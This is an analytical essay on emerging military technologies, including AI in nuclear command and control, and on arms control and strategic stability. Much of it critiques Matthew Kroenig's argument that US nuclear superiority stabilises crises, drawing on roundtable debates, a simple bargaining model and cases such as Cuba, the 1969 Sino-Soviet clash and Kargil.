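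The physicist Christopher Chyba takes a position between the two camps. In *New Technologies & Strategic Stability* (2020), he argues that a technology's effect depends on its own properties, how a state deploys it and the forces it faces. His example is missiles that carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. Planners generally assume that an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one silo. If the silo holds a missile with one warhead, the attacker uses two warheads to destroy one, which is a poor exchange. If the missile carries ten, the attacker destroys ten with two and has a strong reason to strike first. The same ten warheads on a submarine that nobody can find do not give the other side that reason to attack, though they may still make it fear a large first strike.

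The United States put multiple warheads on both silo missiles and submarine missiles during the Cold War. The two deployments affected stability differently, even though the technology and the owner were the same. Kroenig claims only that American technology supports stability on balance, so one example does not refute him, but it shows that a government cannot judge a weapon by its owner alone. Chyba's approach is more useful for choosing between two designs.

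Chyba also asks whether rivals can see an advance. A state that wants a credible missile defence has to test it, and other countries can watch the tests. Secret progress in military AI may go undetected until someone uses the technology, or even afterwards. Rivals are then more likely to assume the worst and adopt a posture that makes them readier to use nuclear weapons.

### The 2026 roundtable

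Seven roundtable essays in *Strategic Stability* (2026), an issue of the *Texas National Security Review*, return to these questions. Only Horowitz's essay is mainly about AI, though the introduction by Harold Trinkunas and Herbert Lin also discusses it at length. Jacquelyn Schneider writes about cyber operations, Cameron Tracy about precision weapons in Ukraine, Rose McDermott about the psychology of leaders, Francis Gavin about the strategist Thomas Schelling, and Lin about excessive optimism about military technology.

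Trinkunas and Lin report in *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* that the contributors are collectively pessimistic about the short to medium term. They cite Kroenig's article in a footnote as sceptical that technology will outweigh politics, but do not respond to its argument. Greitens (2026), the journal's editor, is more cautious, saying in *The (Elusive) Search for Strategic Stability* that the effects may vary by technology, country and leader, and over time, so no single prediction will cover them all.

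Horowitz explains why the effect of AI might change over time. At first people trust a new technology too much, then accidents and disappointments make them trust it too little, and finally, with experience, they come to expect what it can do. He considers the first stage the most dangerous. In the second stage, officers might ignore a good system that could have exposed a false alarm.

He expects states that trust their second-strike forces to take fewer risks with AI. North Korea, Pakistan and Russia may be more tempted by automation because they feel weaker. Autocratic rulers have another motive, since machines cannot refuse a launch order or join a coup. This partly supports Kroenig's view that the owner matters, but the important traits here are insecurity and distrust of one's own army, which a state can have without wanting to change any border.

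### Why a rival would sign a treaty that keeps it weaker

Kroenig thinks the danger lies in who holds the technology, so he wants the leading democracies to invest more and stay ahead, and to use export controls to deny military technology to Russia and China. He would make preserving the current distribution of power the primary aim of arms control. If the technology itself were the danger, he writes, governments should keep it from spreading to any state.

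The United States can invest and restrict exports on its own, but a treaty needs its rivals' consent. A state that expects to fall further behind might agree to freeze the gap, since an arms race would leave it worse off, but one that expects to catch up has no such reason. Kroenig describes China as already ahead in some technologies. The treaty he wants would therefore be hardest to get when a rival is gaining on the United States, which is the case that worries him most.

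Denying technology to rivals could also have a drawback that Kroenig does not consider. He says the United States and its allies must keep their own second-strike capability, but says nothing about Russia's or China's. If Horowitz is right, a rival that loses confidence in its nuclear forces has more reason to automate warning or launch decisions.

When both sides accept limits, each gets something in return. Heather Williams's *Asymmetric Arms Control and Strategic Stability* (2019), which Kroenig cites, discusses scenarios for limiting hypersonic gliders. Rockets launch these weapons, which then manoeuvre towards their targets. In an asymmetric agreement, the two sides limit different things. Russia might accept a cap on its gliders, for example, if the United States limited its missile defences. Acton thinks a strategic arms treaty could easily count rocket-launched gliders. But New START,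 the US-Russian treaty then in force, could be extended only once, until 2026, and Greitens now writes of the collapse of the traditional arms control frameworks.

Arms control could also limit what weapons can do rather than how many each state has. Nelson (2025), in *Ceci N'Est Pas Une Nuke?*, argues that some new technologies may strengthen defences or ease the security dilemma, especially if states combine their spread with limits of this kind. A limit on range, for instance, could allow the drones that defend Taiwan but not those that threaten China's mobile launchers. Such a deal would make Kroenig's best example of stabilising American technology more convincing to Beijing. But it would also protect Taiwan, which may be why Beijing would refuse it.

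AI limits would be harder to inspect than limits on missile range. Chyba doubts that verified treaties can control technologies with such broad uses, and Horowitz notes that nobody can directly observe how autonomous a weapon is. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject such treaties on principle, stressing that AI could greatly increase a state's power. Earlier controls on new weapons often came late. Klare (2020), in *A Strategy for Reducing the Escalatory Dangers of Emerging Technologies*, recalls that efforts to ban poison gas and control nuclear weapons followed their use in the world wars.

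### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made more progress on a narrower rule. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Trinkunas and Lin describe this as an agreement to exclude AI from nuclear command and control. That seems too strong, because a president could make every launch decision and still rely on a false warning from an AI system. Horowitz also lists France and Britain, but not Russia, as having said they will keep AI out of key nuclear decisions.

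In 2025 the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain, an international expert body, proposed going further by setting legally binding limits on AI in nuclear command and control. Horowitz favours a pledge to keep humans in control too, but warns that the states least sure of their second-strike capability may be the least willing to sign. A government that fears losing its leaders in a sudden attack may want a system that retaliates without them. Horowitz also suggests an agreement on accidents involving autonomous weapons, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972. States would share information about these weapons so that other states did not mistake a malfunction for an attack.

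Even rules meant to prevent accidents can conflict with a state's interests. Acton points out that Russia and China may not want to separate their nuclear and conventional forces, because the overlap discourages American attacks on the conventional ones. He is therefore more hopeful about reforms that don't require a treaty. Each nuclear power could appoint a team of civilian specialists to check its war plans and new weapons for escalation risks. In the United States, regional commands plan conventional wars while Strategic Command generally plans nuclear ones, so a planned strike on a Chinese radar might pass review without anyone considering how China would interpret it.

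## The link to the case for US nuclear superiority

In *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018), published three years before the article, Kroenig argues that the United States gains from having a stronger nuclear force than its rivals, even when both sides have a second-strike capability. The article cites the book once, for its attack on "use it or lose it". The article's claim that obvious nuclear superiority may be more stable than parity is also close to the book's main argument.

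The article's six premises do not depend on either point, since a Chinese military edge around Taiwan would be dangerous even if nuclear superiority were worthless. The book is more relevant to the objections to those premises. If superiority keeps the peace, then American technology that helps find Russian or Chinese missiles is welcome, and the alarm it causes in Moscow and Beijing may be acceptable. The book could also support the fifth premise, that Washington would defend a victim of aggression, because a country that expects to suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks to defend its friends.

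### Whether parity makes war more likely

Kroenig makes his claim about parity in a single paragraph. He reasons that two equally strong states find it harder to judge the balance of power and resolve, which makes a settlement harder to reach in the bargaining model. Besides Fearon's article, he cites Douglas Gibler's *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict* (2017) as historical evidence that uneven balances of power are associated with peace.

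This reasoning doesn't apply well to nuclear weapons. In the earlier example of a province worth 100 to each side, disagreement about the odds prevents a deal only if the gains the two sides expect from fighting add up to more than the province's value plus their combined costs of war. Even if each side were certain of victory, those expected gains would total 200, only 100 more than the province is worth. The costs of a nuclear war would be far greater than 100, so misjudging the nuclear balance could not by itself rule out a settlement.

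Kroenig had treated the bargaining model as separate from nuclear crises when he replied to three reviewers of his book in *Roundtable, Volume X, No. 25* (Goldgeier, Glaser and colleagues, 2019). He wrote that, to his knowledge, nobody had used the model to explain nuclear deterrence, and that his own theory differed from it because the model lets states choose war deliberately. Two years later, he used the model to argue that nuclear superiority may be stable.

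In the same reply, he says the United States and Russia have had roughly equal numbers of warheads since the mid-1970s. By that account, their crises over Berlin and Cuba happened while the United States was superior. One pair of countries is weak evidence, but these two hold most of the world's nuclear weapons, and their history does not fit the claim well.

### How superiority is supposed to win a crisis

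Kroenig first published the book's theory in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). The theory starts from brinkmanship, a contest in which each side raises the shared risk of nuclear war to make the other back down. A leader cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would ruin his own country, but he can take steps that make one more likely, such as putting forces on alert. The side that will tolerate more risk wins, unless the crisis leads to nuclear war first.

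Many earlier theorists thought that when two states both had secure nuclear forces, each state's tolerance for the risk of nuclear war depended on how much it cared about the dispute. Kroenig adds that it also depends on how badly each state would suffer in such a war. In his theory, a state has nuclear superiority if it is less vulnerable than its opponent in a nuclear war.

A simplified model, which is an illustration and not Kroenig's own, shows the effect. Suppose a state gains B if its opponent backs down, loses L if it backs down itself, and loses C in a nuclear war. If standing firm leads to war with probability p and to victory otherwise, it is worth (1 − p)B − pC on average. Backing down is worth −L. The state does better to stand firm as long as

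p < (B + L) / (B + C).

Suppose B and L are both 10. If the harm from war would be 100, the state stands firm until the risk of war reaches about 18 percent. If better weapons or defences reduce that harm to 50, the limit rises to 33 percent. But if the harm would be 1,100, reducing it to 1,000 raises the limit only from 1.8 to 2.0 percent. An opponent that would still suffer 1,100 but cared 10 percent more about the dispute, so that its B and L were both 11, would have exactly the same limit.

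Kroenig thinks the United States needs nuclear superiority more than other countries do because it has promised to defend over thirty allies. It might have to face Russia over Estonia and then China over Japan. He also argues that the law of war permits aiming at an enemy's nuclear forces but not threatening to kill civilians.

### The statistical evidence

Kroenig tested the theory on 20 crises between nuclear-armed states, which yield 52 pairs of opponents because some crises involved more than two nuclear powers. The crises come from the International Crisis Behavior Project, the same data set that the 2021 article uses to count Soviet provocations. Kroenig counted a state as winning if it achieved its basic goals, and as superior if it had more warheads than its opponent. Superior states were more likely to win, and the result held after he allowed for conventional strength and for how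 states choose which crises to enter. He also found some evidence that the stakes of the dispute affect who wins.

Fifty-two pairs provide less evidence than 52 independent cases would, because pairs from the same crisis share many of its causes. Warhead numbers are also only a rough guide to vulnerability. In the roundtable, Negeen Pegahi of the US Naval War College imagines a war in which a country of one billion people would lose 34 million and a country of 100 million would lose 33 million. If superiority is judged by total losses, the smaller country is superior, even though it would lose 33 percent of its people and the larger country about 3 percent.

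Kroenig replies that warhead numbers are the best measure available for every nuclear state in every year. He suspects that detailed calculations would almost never change which side counts as superior. He also reports that population made no significant difference to his statistical results.

Preble and Ruiz (2026), in the Stimson Center report *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, cite contrary evidence from Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann's 2017 book *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive Diplomacy*. The book found that states with nuclear weapons succeeded in 16 percent of their attempts to coerce opponents without them, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded in 33 percent of their attempts. Because a nuclear monopoly is the most extreme form of superiority, this is some evidence against Kroenig's view. It does not directly refute him, because nuclear powers may make larger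 demands and his own test covers only crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons.

### Whether extra warheads matter in a very large war

Charles Glaser, a leading theorist of MAD, accepts that superiority would help the United States against a country with few warheads, such as North Korea. He disputes its value between rivals that can each devastate the other. He argues in the roundtable that society might collapse once tens of warheads had hit major American cities and transport hubs, and that hundreds more would add little to the damage. If so, C in the model would have stopped rising by then. Estimates based on blast deaths leave out fire, fallout and the misery of the survivors.

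Kroenig answers that millions of people would survive even a very large attack and that officials have a duty to protect them. He asks why leaders would stop caring about further losses at some threshold, and what fixed level of risk they would accept beyond it. He says that level cannot be zero, because both superpowers ran some risk of nuclear war at the height of the Cold War.

In the model, leaders could run real risks even if extra warheads made no difference to them. If C stays at 1,000 no matter how many more warheads land, the limit stays at about 2 percent unless the stakes change.

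Kroenig has better evidence in what American officials did. In 1979, when the Soviet Union had more than 20,000 nuclear weapons, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told Congress that it was important to target Soviet nuclear forces to limit the damage from a war. Officials who believe that superiority protects their country may be bolder in a crisis, whether or not they are right. But Brown's testimony does not show that Soviet leaders gave way because of that belief.

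Kroenig also says Glaser concedes that no current American rivalry, even with Russia, meets the conditions for MAD. In the footnote, Glaser says only that this arguably follows from Kroenig's own calculations, in which Russian retaliation would destroy 12 American cities. In the main text, Glaser writes that, by standard definitions, one of the three rivals Kroenig examined (Russia, China and North Korea) is capable of assured destruction. They agree about North Korea but disagree about Russia, where the stakes are highest.

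Glaser also objects to the list of crises. He would drop cases such as the Congo in 1964 and Angola in 1975 because he thinks nuclear war was too unlikely to influence anyone. The more serious US-Soviet crises on the list took place before MAD was clearly established. Kroenig replies that dropping the mild cases would bias the test, because a weaker state may recognize its disadvantage and give way before the danger grows. He is right about the bias, but the outcome of a mild crisis cannot show whether the loser feared the other side's arsenal or did not care much about the dispute. Kroenig accepts that there are too few US-Soviet crises from the height of the Cold War to test his theory easily against MAD.

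### Cuba, the Sino-Soviet border and Kargil

Michael Krepon, an arms-control specialist who co-founded the Stimson Center, argued in *The Logic of Nuclear Superiority* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018) that the case for superiority rests on a few serious crises. Preble and Ruiz examine the same crises using declassified documents and transcripts. Both works criticise Kroenig's book rather than his 2021 article, and his 2019 reply does not mention Krepon.

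The Cuban missile crisis ended in 1962 when the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles. Kroenig attributes the withdrawal partly to American nuclear superiority. His strongest evidence is a memo from General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to the defence secretary. Taylor wrote that the United States had the strategic advantage and that this was "no time to run scared". Krepon points out that the United States also had stronger conventional forces around Cuba, and that it succeeded only by agreeing to remove its missiles from Turkey and leave Fidel Castro in power.

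Preble and Ruiz use President Kennedy's secret recordings of his meetings to show that he took little comfort from American nuclear superiority. "They've got enough to blow us up now anyway," he said on the first day of the Cuban missile crisis. He later secretly offered to remove American missiles from Turkey, although advisers such as McGeorge Bundy had warned that such a trade would destroy allies' trust.

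This evidence undermines the claim that only the Soviets backed down. It weakens the theory less, because the theory is about which side was more afraid. Kennedy's fear would refute it only if Khrushchev was no more afraid than Kennedy.

Preble and Ruiz also describe how American ships dropped depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. Its commander thought war had begun and ordered the launch of a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused to consent. Kroenig's test records who won a crisis, so it does not measure how close this one came to nuclear war.

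The 1969 conflict between China and the Soviet Union is a better example of a nuclear threat that worked. Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards in March and killed 31 of them. Moscow, which had far more nuclear weapons than Beijing, hinted widely that it might destroy China's nuclear sites, and in September Beijing agreed to talks. Kroenig calls this "a rare case of successful nuclear compellence". Krepon objects that the threats won no local concessions and that a border agreement came only 22 years later.

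Preble and Ruiz go further, saying that Moscow did not make China do anything it was not already inclined to do. That is hard to reconcile with their statement that Beijing had been resisting talks. They are more convincing about the dangers. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously only after the CIA's director said publicly that Moscow had been sounding out other governments about a strike. In October those leaders fled the capital and put China's nuclear forces on full alert for the only time in the country's history.

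In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into the Kargil area of Indian-held Kashmir, and India drove them out. Kroenig treats India as the side with nuclear superiority. Krepon doubts that anyone knew which side was ahead, because the estimate Kroenig uses counts material that could have become warheads, and Pakistan may have had the lead.

Pegahi argues that neither India nor Pakistan behaved in the Kargil conflict as the theory predicts. Pakistan started the conflict, and India forbade its forces to cross the Line of Control, even to hit supply depots. India's army chief, V. P. Malik, recalled that the nuclear factor never came up in the government's meetings. Kroenig answers that the theory is about probabilities and Pakistan's move is an exception, that other Indian officials did mention the nuclear balance, and that India was cautious but still willing to escalate further than Pakistan. But if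 both India's restraint and its willingness to escalate fit the theory, Kargil is a poor test of it. India's stronger conventional forces explain the outcome at least as well.

### Why the weaker side would enter a crisis

Todd Sechser's review of the book, published after Kroenig's reply in 2019, raises a logical problem. As Preble and Ruiz summarise it, if both sides know the nuclear balance, the weaker one should see that it will lose and concede at once, so no crisis occurs. If they do not know the balance, it cannot determine who backs down.

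This dilemma is slightly oversimplified. Two states may know exactly how much each would suffer in a war but not how much the other cares about the dispute. A weaker state might then enter a crisis hoping that its opponent cares less. But this defence of Kroenig's theory implies that the stakes of the dispute matter at least as much as the number of warheads each side has.

Preble and Ruiz cite research along these lines by Lauren Sukin, including a 2023 article for the Carnegie Endowment, *When Nuclear Superiority Isn't Superior*. The article finds that a lead in warheads brings no advantage in lopsided crises, or even backfires, because weaker states show more resolve when their survival is at stake. The model gives the same result. Suppose the weaker side would lose 100 in a war, and 90 by backing down because its government would fall. With B still at 10, it will stand firm up to a risk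 of 91 percent. A superior opponent that would lose only 50 in a war, and for which B and L are both 10, will stand firm only up to 33 percent.

### Whether superiority fits with two secure second strikes

US nuclear superiority is compatible with the second-strike capability that Kroenig wants the United States and its allies to keep. It is also compatible with a secure second strike for Russia or China, because two countries can each devastate the other even if one would suffer somewhat less. However, the main ways to suffer less are to destroy the enemy's weapons before launch and intercept the rest, which are also the ways to take away its second strike.

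If American forces would reduce the damage from a war only from 1,100 to 1,000, Russia keeps its deterrent and the United States gains very little in a crisis. A cut from 100 to 50 would bring a large gain, but only against a country whose force is small enough to be in danger. Superiority therefore helps most against the rivals with the most reason to automate their warning systems or plan an early launch. Kroenig rejects "use it or lose it" reasoning, but he concedes in his 2019 reply that a future leader might act on it anyway.

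Superiority can also make a crisis more dangerous when it works as intended. Glaser cites a 2003 article by Robert Powell, who argued that a less vulnerable United States might be more likely to suffer a nuclear attack because it would press harder in a crisis. Suppose the risk of nuclear war rises steadily until one side gives in, and the rival will tolerate a risk of up to 30 percent. If the United States will tolerate only 18 percent, it backs down when the risk reaches that level. If superiority raises the American limit to 33 percent, the United States wins, but both countries have first run a 30 percent risk of nuclear war. Superiority makes the world safer only if it prevents enough crises from starting, and Soviet superiority did not deter China in 1969.

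Preble and Ruiz conclude that a force able to retaliate after any attack is sufficient. But they limit their argument to deterring nuclear attacks on a country's own people, territory and forces, while Kroenig wants more than that mainly to defend allies. An American promise to risk its own cities for an ally is harder to believe than a promise to retaliate for an attack on those cities, and Preble and Ruiz do not explain how a merely sufficient force would make the promise to allies credible.

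Kroenig has helped turn these ideas into policy. He was one of 12 members of a congressional commission that in 2023 called for an American nuclear force "either larger in size, different in composition, or both" to deal with Russia and China together. In his 2021 article, he expected China's arsenal to at least double within a decade. To keep a clear lead over China as that arsenal grows, and to gain one over Russia, the United States would have to expand its own forces. Russia and China could respond by expanding theirs further, which would create an arms race.
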